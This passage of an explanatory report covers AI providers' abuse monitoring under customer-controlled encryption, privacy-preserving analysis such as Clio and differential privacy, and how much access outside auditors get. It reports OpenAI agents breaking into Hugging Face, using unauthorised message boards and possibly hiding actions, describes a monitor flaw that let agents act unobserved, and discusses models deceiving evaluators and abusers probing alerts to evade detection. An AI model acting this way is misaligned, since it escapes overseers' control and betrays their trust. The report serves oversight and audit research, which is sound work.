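| Who controls the keys | The company storing the data, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
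| Who runs the scans | Automated systems on the provider's side | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic, or Amazon or Google on their platforms |
| Who investigates a flag | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer | The customer |
| What the AI company learns from a flag | Potentially the full conversation | Category and severity | An alert and metadata |

The system doesn't cover uploaded files, batch results, code-execution environments or the sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts. These features lack its privacy protection but may still be monitored, since Anthropic stores their data under its ordinary rules. Workspaces set up for US health-privacy law can't use the system yet, which rules out some hospitals.

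AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that Bedrock customers eligible for Anthropic's program will have ZDR until 31 December 2026. After that, Amazon will keep all traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks. Amazon doesn't share these records with the companies that make the models. If a customer lets Amazon spread its requests across regions, Amazon stores each record in the region where it processed the request. A bank that has to keep its data in one country would need to turn that option off.

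Anthropic's general terms allow it to keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even under ZDR. But it tells customers of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards that it keeps no copies once the data reach their storage. The bank's lawyers should ask which statement applies to a flagged conversation.

### When the customer is the abuser

Alerting the customer works well when an outsider has stolen an employee's password. The bank wants to stop the thief, and its security team can ask the employee whether she sent the requests, while Anthropic's reviewers would have only the text. It also works well when an agent exceeds its instructions, because the bank knows what it asked the agent to do.

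A company that is itself misusing the model has no interest in investigating the alerts it receives. It can reply that its staff were conducting an authorised security test, and the provider can't read the conversations to check. A corrupt manager in an honest company could do much the same if he controlled the queue of alerts.

OpenAI can still act on the category and severity alone. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that enforcement continues to apply to all traffic under the temporary ZDR arrangement, and that Anthropic may withdraw the arrangement after misuse. Both companies also restrict these services to customers they consider eligible, which should make it harder for a criminal group to sign up under an invented name but won't stop a real company with a bad purpose.

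An alert without the text of the conversation is weak evidence. Suppose a provider has 10,000 business customers, and ten of them are planning attacks. Its software flags nine of the ten, but also flags 1% of the honest customers. That produces about 109 alerts, only nine of them real. If the provider suspends every flagged customer, about 100 honest companies lose a service they may depend on. If it accepts every reasonable explanation, the nine attackers will keep their access by giving one.

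An abuser can also use alerts to learn how to avoid triggering them. A dishonest customer could try part of a plan, wait to see whether a Safety Case appears, and use the reference numbers to learn which conversations triggered it. Providers keep their monitoring rules secret to prevent this. They could delay the alerts or make them less specific, but honest security teams would then have less information to act on.

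Misuse is also harder to find when attackers use accounts at several companies. Anthropic justified the 30-day rule by saying it needed to connect activity across accounts. If each customer's conversations are stored separately under a separate key, a scan of one company's records can connect that company's accounts but can't match their text against another company's. The provider might still compare different customers' records, but only the metadata.

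A neutral investigator would help with disputed alerts. If any two of the bank, the provider and an auditor could unlock a flagged conversation, the provider and the auditor could open it without the bank. If the bank wouldn't accept a human reader, an AI auditor in an enclave could report only whether the conversation names a target outside the bank. Either method would weaken the promise that only the bank's staff can look at its conversations, but just for the flagged ones.

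The investigator would also need to know that the evidence was genuine. A customer that controls its storage could delete an incriminating conversation or replace it with an innocent one. If the provider kept a salted hash of every conversation it handed over, an auditor could detect a replacement. The customer could still refuse to produce the original, but the provider could treat that as grounds to end the contract.

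### Clio: patterns across many accounts

Some misuse appears as a pattern across hundreds of accounts, and a provider can look for such patterns without its staff reading individual conversations. Anthropic built a system for this called Clio, described it in a 2024 paper, and renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026.

Suppose a customer pastes in a letter from her landlord and asks how to challenge a rent increase. One of Anthropic's models, instructed to leave out names and other identifying details, reads the conversation and writes a short summary, such as "asks for help disputing a rent increase". Another program turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers, and uses these to sort the summaries into groups. A model then reads a sample of the summaries in each group and gives the group a title and description. The software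 discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model checks the rest for remaining private details. The system then arranges the groups by subject for analysts to browse.

Anthropic tested Clio on almost 20,000 artificial conversations whose subjects were already known. Clio recovered the mix of subjects with about 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Artificial conversations are probably tidier than real ones, and the test covered common subjects, so the result is little evidence of how often Clio would detect a small attack.

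Clio has caught coordinated abuse by a network of automated accounts, which used similarly structured prompts to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the pattern did, so Anthropic removed the accounts. Removing them required someone to trace a group of conversations back to the accounts behind it. Anthropic therefore restricts the results of safety investigations to a small number of authorised staff, and the privacy of those results depends on its access controls.

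The minimum group size protects people with unusual problems, but it also protects unusual attackers. If a group needs at least 50 accounts to appear, an attacker with three accounts stays hidden unless the software puts them in a larger group. The limit can also fail to protect privacy. Someone who suspected that a particular person was discussing a rare illness could open 49 accounts, discuss the same illness on each, and see whether a group appeared.

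The other protections depend on a model following instructions. It will usually leave out a name, but it may fail to remove a rare job and a small town that together identify someone. Such failures matter more when people outside the company can see the results, as in the 2026 pilot with outside researchers. An audit can look for private details in the summaries Clio has already produced, but it can't guarantee that later summaries will contain none.

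Clio has to read conversations before it can summarise them, and Anthropic originally excluded organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements from it. A similar program for the bank would have to run on the bank's own storage.

### What differential privacy would guarantee

Differential privacy replaces such instructions with a mathematical limit. The basic idea is that a published result should be almost as likely whether or not any particular person's data were included:

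```
P(result with her data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without her data)
```

The inequality must also hold with the two probabilities swapped. ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0.5, no result can be more than about 1.65 times as likely with her data as without it, so an observer can learn only a little from the result about whether she is in the data. This holds whatever else the observer knows, which a minimum group size can't guarantee.

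The count of customers with gambling debts fell from 212 to 211 when one customer left. The provider can draw the noise for this count from a Laplace distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a sharp peak. The average size of the noise here is 1/ε, so at ε = 0.5 the published count is off by two on average, and about 95% of the time it is within six of the true figure. A manager can still see that roughly 200 customers have gambling debts, but can't tell from the change that this customer was one of them.

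The protection weakens each time the provider publishes a new count of the same people, because someone can average the counts and cancel much of the noise. The values of ε add up, so 30 daily counts at 0.5 each make 15. The limit is then e^15, or more than three million, which is too high to guarantee much privacy. To keep the month's total at 0.5, the provider would have to make the noise in each count 30 times as large, and a daily count of 212 would then be off by 60 on average.

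The same guarantee makes differential privacy unsuitable for catching a lone attacker, because it hides the difference that any one account makes. Suppose an alarm satisfies the inequality at ε = 0.5 for each account and has a 0.1% chance of going off when there is no attack. Adding one attacker's account can raise that chance to at most 0.165%. For ten accounts working together, the factor is e^5, so the limit rises to about 15%. For 14 or more, the calculated limit exceeds 100% and is no longer useful.

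A provider could therefore publish differentially private figures on how much fraud or spam it sees, and use differential privacy to notice a large campaign. To find one stolen login at the bank, a program has to examine that login's conversations and produce a result that depends heavily on them. The provider can't remove that dependence, but it can restrict who receives the result.

### Checking an agent's actions while they stay encrypted

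Homomorphic encryption is another way to check data without reading it. Suppose the bank's agent wants to send $9,000 to a new recipient, and the bank has hired a security company to approve the agent's actions. The bank's software turns the action into a few numbers, such as the amount and the age of the recipient's account, and encrypts them with the bank's key. The security company runs its rules on the encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted verdict, which the bank decrypts to decide whether to make or block the payment. This hides the payment from the security company and the rules from the bank, though the bank could learn something about the rules by testing many payments.

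Running a language model under homomorphic encryption is too slow, so the check works on a short list of numbers, which leaves out context. A $9,000 payment may look normal in those numbers even though the agent is making it because of a malicious instruction in a customer's letter. The agent also has to wait for the result before it acts. This delay hardly matters for one payment, but it could seriously slow an agent that takes hundreds of small steps.

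The method makes most sense when the checker is a separate company. If the provider runs the model in the ordinary way, the model produces the proposed payment in plain text on the provider's machines, so encrypting it afterwards doesn't hide it from the provider.

The bank could also ignore the verdict, since only the bank can decrypt it. This is fine for a customer that wants protection from its own agent. To restrain a dishonest customer, the parties would have to divide the key so that the security company also learned the verdict, or set up the payment system to require signed proof of approval before moving any money.

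## How much access does an outside auditor need?

An auditor can use a check on encrypted payments or a proof of a test score to answer a question written in advance. To look for a fault that nobody has described yet, the auditor needs to explore more freely. The bank's provider therefore has to decide how much access to give the auditor to its model, records and staff.

### From answers to interviews

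*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what auditors can do with the model, what they learn about how the company built and tested it, and how long they have. Access to the model can be black-box (prompts and answers only), grey-box (some of the internals) or white-box (all of them).

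| What auditors can use | What it lets them do | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Look for harmful replies, with the safeguards on or off | Rivals training on the answers; misuse of an unguarded version |
| Probabilities of the next word | Measure rare behaviour with fewer queries | Clues to the model's size and design |
| Activations, the numbers each layer computes on the way to an answer | Look for signs of deception or hidden knowledge | Reconstruction of parts of the model |
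| Weights, or operations that depend on them | Search efficiently for inputs that defeat the safeguards; retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities | Theft of the whole model, if a copy gets out |
| Training data | Tell reasoning from recall; find illegal or private material | Trade secrets, personal data, lawsuits |
| Documents and staff | Compare written rules with practice | Exposure of unrepaired weaknesses; staff time |

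An auditor who can see word probabilities needs far fewer queries. Suppose the bank's agent has a 2% chance of answering "yes" when a customer asks to skip an identity check. An auditor who sees only answers might ask 100 times and get anywhere from zero to five yeses. With the probabilities, the auditor gets the 2% from one query. The probabilities help less with long replies, whose meaning depends on many words.

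The labels aren't standard. Charnock and colleagues count word probabilities as grey-box access, while Brundage and colleagues include the raw scores behind those probabilities in the lowest of four "assurance levels" for audits of whole companies. An audit at that level takes a few weeks to a few months and costs perhaps $300,000 to $600,000, and the auditors accept most of the company's statements without verifying them. The second level adds grey-box access, incident records and interviews across several departments. It costs $1 million or more, and auditors can catch a company that reports only its favourable test results. At the third level, auditors have white-box access to every model and the authority to examine anything, over several years. At the fourth, they assume that the company is trying to deceive them. Either of the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year.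 In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought the fourth was not yet feasible.

Time is often what auditors lack most. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says that at least 20 business days are often necessary. Deeper access would help little on such a schedule, because auditors need time to build the tools that use it.

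### Why developers hold back

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) puts the cost of training an advanced model by early 2025 at tens of millions of dollars. A thief who copies the weights gets the benefit of that spending.

Smaller disclosures can also leak secrets. A model computes its scores for tens of thousands of possible next words from a much shorter list of internal numbers. Someone who collects enough sets of scores can work out the list's length, which reveals part of the design. A rival can train its own model on the answers alone, so even black-box access carries some risk.

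An auditor's access can also affect the privacy of users, whose posts and videos may be in the training data. Data protection law may stop the developer from sharing that data. Charnock and colleagues point out that auditors who work for several AI companies can unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A dishonest auditor could also use a model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack.

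Some motives for secrecy are less respectable. Bucknall and colleagues note that hiding training data can protect a developer from copyright claims, and that hiding a model's exact version makes it easier to test one version and sell another.

### Why auditors want to see more

No auditor can try every prompt. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, an auditor could test thousands of ordinary prompts and would probably not find the problem. With white-box access, auditors can calculate which changes to a prompt make a forbidden answer more likely, and use those calculations to guide their search.

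Access to training data helps auditors interpret what they find. Bucknall and colleagues recall that GPT-4 impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing diagrams. The drawing is less impressive if the training data contained many TikZ drawings of animals, and an online forum had collected many.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an auditing game from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). A team with the model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team limited to an API (a connection for sending prompts and receiving answers) did not. Because the successful team had both weights and data, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Goyal and colleagues also cite research in which lie detectors that used a model's internals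 did only slightly better than those that used its answers.

Some audit questions are about the provider's conduct rather than the model. To find out whether the provider followed its own release rules, the bank's auditor would need decision records and interviews with the people who made the decisions, and the model's activations wouldn't help.

### Can more queries make up for less access?

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much each resource helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as the auditor, and gave each probe a set amount of three resources: access to the model's internals, queries to the model, and computing power, measured by the probe's size. They ran every combination 64 times. When two combinations scored the same, they could work out how much of one resource replaces another, such as how many extra queries make up for losing access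 to a layer.

In the first task, the probes estimated a fairness gap:

```
gap = |average decision for group A − average decision for group B|
```

The audited models were 1,650 tiny yes-or-no classifiers with five inputs each, trained on artificial data. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points for medium and large probes. Using a larger probe cut the error by 2 to 10 points, but giving the probe access to the classifiers' internals cut it by only 1 to 3 points.

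This is expected because the gap depends only on decisions the auditor can already see. The main difficulty is random error. If the bank's agent grants about half of all refund requests, an auditor who compares 50 customers under 65 with 50 over 65 should expect an error of around ten percentage points. With 5,000 in each group, the error falls to about one point. For this audit, the provider could keep its internals secret and let the auditor run more queries instead.

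The second task was to catch a developer that answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues used 1,500 similar classifiers. To make the substituted responses plausible, they took each one from a nearby input on which the model was about equally confident but reached the opposite decision. They scored the probes by the probability that a probe would rank a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

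Probes given only the decision scored about 0.50, whether they had one query per model or 1,400. On average, access to the raw score behind the decision added 0.08, the last internal layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05. The resulting detector, at about 0.69, is still weak, though the average includes probes with very little data. The simulated developer sent real internals from the wrong input. A developer that forged internals to fit would be harder to catch. A zero-knowledge proof linking the input, the committed model and the answer would expose the swap without revealing any layer.

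The third task, lie detection, used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Each had judged about 450 statements true or false several times, sometimes under instructions to deceive. The probes received the question and the reply but not the instructions. With 3,000 labelled replies and no internal layers, they scored 0.90 on average. With only 100 replies and one internal layer, they scored 0.92, so adding one layer helped more than using 30 times as much data. With 3,000 replies and one layer, they scored 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 replies.

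How well extra data could substitute for access to a model's layers varied from model to model. For Mistral, it could make up for the missing layers. Probes that used only the replies scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, so a rule based on one model could require too much or too little access to another.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on. With the most data and full access to the layers, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and the lower score is the better guide for an auditor looking for unfamiliar deception. In one test, a model lied by changing its usual answer under pressure, and probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. More training data often made the results slightly worse, perhaps because the probes learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie.

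More of one resource can therefore replace another only if it provides the information the auditor needs. Charnock and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing that different kinds of access don't appear to be substitutes, because a backdoor may stay hidden from black-box tests even if the auditor has the whole training set. But they also suggest that deeper access could partly offset a short deadline, a limited form of the trade that Goyal and colleagues measured.

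The numbers shouldn't go into a contract. Two of the three tasks used models far smaller than any commercial chatbot. To estimate fairness gaps, the probes were first trained on 1,155 models whose gaps the researchers already knew, while the bank's auditor has one model whose gap is unknown. The published charts show the best of 64 runs, chosen on the test cases, so an auditor with one attempt would probably do worse. The experiments also gave no access beyond activations, so they don't measure the value of weights, training data or interviews. The successful team in the auditing game had weights and training data.

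### Looking without taking a copy

A company can let auditors inspect confidential material without letting them keep copies. For documents, Charnock and colleagues suggest on-site reading rooms, escorts, accounts that expire automatically, and logs of every file opened, all of which are routine in other industries. For models, the developer can keep the weights on its own servers, run the operations auditors request, and return only the results.

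Auditors can work on site and still have limited access. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could investigate only seven questions agreed beforehand and couldn't query the main model involved.

OpenAI and Anthropic have given the UK and US government AI institutes more help with some tests, by sharing several versions of their safety filters and details of the filters' design and known weaknesses. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues had found no case of outside evaluators testing a closed model with white-box access. Trask, Messing and colleagues write in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that evaluators do get direct access to weights for certain high-stakes tests, but that these evaluators tend to be people with close ties to the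 developer, such as its employees.

Auditors can also test private records without seeing them. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, arranged this in 2023 with the French video platform Dailymotion. Dailymotion stored private records on a secure server showing how strongly its algorithm recommended each video, and gave outside researchers invented data in the same format. The researchers used the invented data to write a program that tested whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. After Dailymotion read and approved the program, the server ran it on the real records. The researchers received only the result, and found no disproportionate promotion of these videos.

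The arrangement avoided a long legal review because Dailymotion did not hand over any private records. But Dailymotion could have refused any question, and the researchers had to trust that it had loaded complete and genuine records. Bluemke and colleagues suggest sharing the power to approve such research among several bodies, such as funders and groups that protect vulnerable people. This would weaken the company's veto only if the other bodies could outvote it.

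### The auditor has secrets too

Dailymotion read the researchers' program before running it. This did little harm in a study of old records, but the same review could invalidate a safety test, because a developer that sees the questions in advance can train its model to answer them.

Leaks also happen by accident. Trask and colleagues cite a study by Xu and others that found strong evidence that roughly half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions. Questions about cyberattacks or biological weapons may be dangerous in themselves, so a government institute has another reason to keep them secret.

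Bucknall and colleagues argue that privacy has to run both ways, and define the problem as an overlap in each direction:

```
developer's secrets ∩ what the auditor needs   ≠ ∅
auditor's secrets   ∩ what the developer needs ≠ ∅
```

The symbol ∩ means "the overlap between", and ≠ ∅ means "is not empty". The developer may not need to see the test questions, but it does need to know that auditors are staying within the agreed limits and protecting what they see. Watching them work is the obvious way to check, but it reveals the test to the developer.

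The auditor's methods may need to be kept confidential too. Volkswagen's software recognised the official emissions test from the steering wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure, and might not have been able to if the company had known less about the procedure. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the model throughout.

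A promise of zero data retention isn't enough if nobody can verify it. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set away from the company's servers. They accepted that the semi-private questions might leak.

There are two good objections to secret tests. The first is that outsiders can't judge a test they can't read, and keeping a bad test secret has no benefit. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body could examine evaluators on the public's behalf, with more openness for less sensitive subjects. The second is that developers know their own models best. After an early outside audit, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give auditors more information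 about the model, even if the auditors then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knew. That seems better when the auditor suspects the developer, but it wastes time when both are looking for the same fault.

### Two secrets in one enclave

In 2024, OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute to test an enclave designed to hold both sides' secrets. The test took under two hours and used public stand-ins for those secrets, with GPT-2 as the model and five rows from a biology dataset as the questions. Anthropic could also read the institute's test program, and the institute could see the model's architecture.

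The 2026 trial that Trask and colleagues describe used real secrets. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller commercial models. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, supplied private questions from its AILuminate safety test, and Singapore's AI safety institute supplied its own prompts about harmful content in a local context. The enclave ran on an Nvidia H100 chip, whereas the *Attestable Audits* prototype was limited to ordinary processors.

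As in *Attestable Audits*, both sides check an attestation before they upload anything. Each includes a fresh random number in its request, so nobody can pass off an old attestation as new. One party starts the enclave and pays for it, but its only special power is to switch the enclave off. Nothing runs until both sides have approved the programs.

Programs are harder to approve when they are secret too. Google's code for running the model may reveal how the model works, and the evaluator's code may reveal how the evaluator scores answers. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its program, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. These functions can do things like multiply two tables of numbers, but they can't open a network connection. The developer still has to limit how many numbers the programs can send out as results, because hidden scoring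 code could otherwise leak parts of the model through the scores.

The pilot's main weakness was that it ran on Google's cloud service, when Google also owned the model and employed many of the paper's authors. In October 2025, researchers forged attestations with only physical access to a server, which Google has. This weakens Trask and colleagues' argument that a cloud company would have to collude with the chipmaker to see inside the enclave. A separate host would protect the evaluator better, as it would the bank.

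Both enclave trials also used prepared sets of prompts. If an answer looks odd, the auditor can't run a new program to investigate without the developer's approval. An embedded evaluator can follow up more freely. NPR reports that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture will have employee-like access at Anthropic, under the first contract of this kind. But an evaluator who works on the company's systems may find it much harder to keep the test questions secret from the company.

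## Who decides what an auditor may publish?

An embedded evaluator may learn a lot about a company, but the public learns only what the evaluator is free to publish. Suppose half of all AI companies have a serious fault in their safeguards, and auditors find such faults 80% of the time and never report one that isn't there. If auditors publish everything, a clean report lowers a reader's estimate of the chance that a company has a fault from 50% to about 17%. If companies can edit bad reports into clean ones, and all of them do, every report is clean and the reader's estimate stays at 50%, even though the companies know about the faults the auditors found.

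A company that admits auditors voluntarily can stop admitting them. An auditor who could publish anything might describe a weakness before anyone had fixed it, or reveal how the company trains its models. In October 2026, Reuters reported that AI companies also feared embedded staff would carry proprietary information to rivals. A person familiar with the companies' past dealings told Reuters that when auditors' evidence overlaps with company secrets, the result can be arguments and redactions.

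Developers have often had final approval over what auditors publish. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies, that it reported outside testers' findings in its own safety documents "where possible and relevant". In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement. METR warned readers at the top of the post that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it.

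METR had more freedom in another project that year. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that, except where noted, none of the companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. The terms varied by project, even for the same evaluator and company.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack has the best-documented terms of this kind. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms they agreed with OpenAI on 29 July.

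The agreement listed seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI also set the period, 26 June to 13 July.

The investigators could not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were adequate. These limits probably kept more information from readers than any later redaction. OpenAI said in a public talk that agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and had kept breaking into its systems after 13 July, but both fell outside the agreed dates.

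OpenAI planned a two-day visit. It gave the investigators about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. They asked how OpenAI had selected them, and it invited them back on 5 and 6 August. In their second draft, the investigators pointed out gaps. OpenAI then invited them again on 15 and 16 August and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 distinct transcripts. If the work had ended on schedule, the report would have been based on roughly a fifth of them.

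To test whether the larger set of transcripts was complete, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted did not rule out that other transcripts were missing.

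The late delivery still affected the report. The investigators couldn't repeat all their earlier experiments on the full set, so some passages may omit relevant events. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in the agents' plan, but it was an agent's name. They added some episodes after leaving the building, when they could no longer check the records. They had six days to go through over a thousand very long transcripts, so they handed much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. METR warns that these agents made mistakes and that it can't rule out deliberate deception.

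METR took no payment, in line with its policy, but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI raised the limits on how fast the investigators could use those models, and nine of its researchers answered their questions in some depth. METR praised this cooperation and called the exercise an excellent precedent.

The only publication right METR and Redwood had secured in advance was to describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could redact anything else that wasn't already public, for any reason. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some quantities, part of an agent's name, and some background on how it had trained and used the internal model behind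 most of the attack.

OpenAI commented on more than confidential details, and METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. In a footnote, they say they knew a harsh experience might discourage companies from inviting investigators after future incidents, and that this influenced their decisions while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions, and it was honest of them to disclose this influence, but a reader can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been blunter.

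OpenAI gave them less freedom in a second project that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each nonprofit tested the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could read internal code but worked under escort, on OpenAI computers that never left the building. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored.

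OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October. The evaluators, the nonprofits METR and Redwood, could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards in use, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. Keeping the details from attackers was reasonable, but that doesn't explain why the evaluators couldn't say whether a passage was missing.

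### What the companies promised in September

The September pledges came soon after the Hugging Face report. In an essay calling for slower development of advanced AI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company. Reuters quotes him as saying that the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

Sam Altman, his counterpart at OpenAI, made a similar commitment on 12 September, promising evaluators "employee-like access", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Days later OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence", though companies could still protect sensitive information. A company could keep its promise about access and break the one about publication, or the reverse.

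Evaluators answered with an open letter setting out minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers signed it, including neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The letter called for evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access to the companies, and be protected from retaliation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions a further condition, which is that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

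Anthropic's choice of Accenture as its first embedded evaluator is hard to reconcile with that condition. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, but Accenture and Anthropic have had a joint business group since December 2025, and Anthropic pays for the evaluation. Anthropic said that standards for access, reporting and funding were not yet settled, and that it was discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own money.

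The argument for paying evaluators is that someone has to fund their work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need a workable business model. Most are small nonprofits, while the companies they examine release new models faster each year.

On 29 September, the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement whose four measures include independent evaluation. It did not specify how the evaluations should work, so the evaluators had to negotiate with each company.

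### Talks and dismissals in October

Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. One of them said that Anthropic's position towards some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October. The companies were also considering having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An observer could stop an evaluator from copying secrets, but would also discourage staff from speaking openly.

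Anthropic replied that this description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them until the two sides had established a working relationship. If Anthropic often hires new firms, this exception could leave the promise with little effect, and Anthropic didn't say in its reply how long the approval period would last.

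One example is the review of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by METR, an established partner. Tom's Guide reports that METR was unpaid, that Anthropic had the chance to edit the summary, and that METR approved the final text.

OpenAI told Reuters that it was not seeking the right to approve the whole text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. Some of its earlier dealings with METR don't fit that description. In June, METR needed OpenAI staff to approve its whole post, and in the monitoring project that summer, the evaluators couldn't decide on their own to reveal the redactions.

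Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for privileged access, even if nobody tells them so. A company that controls access can influence a report without censoring it.

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believed OpenAI had really fired him for repeatedly warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

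Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In a letter published on 8 October, the three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators and warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

OpenAI gave a different account. It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that their views on safety had nothing to do with the firings. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company wasn't more specific. Thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* relays OpenAI's further claim that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. OpenAI also said that it agreed with the letter's recommendations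 and remained committed to outside evaluators.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute on this evidence. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers broke an internal rule while doing what they thought their job required. Either way, employees now know that contact with an auditor can come up when they lose their jobs. That makes interviews less useful, because an engineer who isn't sure what she may say will probably say less.

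### The agreements of 16 November

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers; Transluce, which studies how to examine and evaluate AI systems; and Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise to give all four some of the resources its own researchers have, including source code, training data and monitoring systems.

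The table draws on the organisations' announcements and press accounts of them. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved at some point in its training.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and correcting models during training |
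| Access | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, flagged behaviour | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | Selected models, tests, results and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Duration | Four months, with a team of six | Not reported | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Not reported |
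| Who chooses interviewees | OpenAI, though Apollo may ask for others | No interviews listed | OpenAI | No interviews listed |
| Redaction | OpenAI may request it for confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may redact confidential material | OpenAI may redact confidential material; results on internal-only models stay private | OpenAI may redact confidential material |
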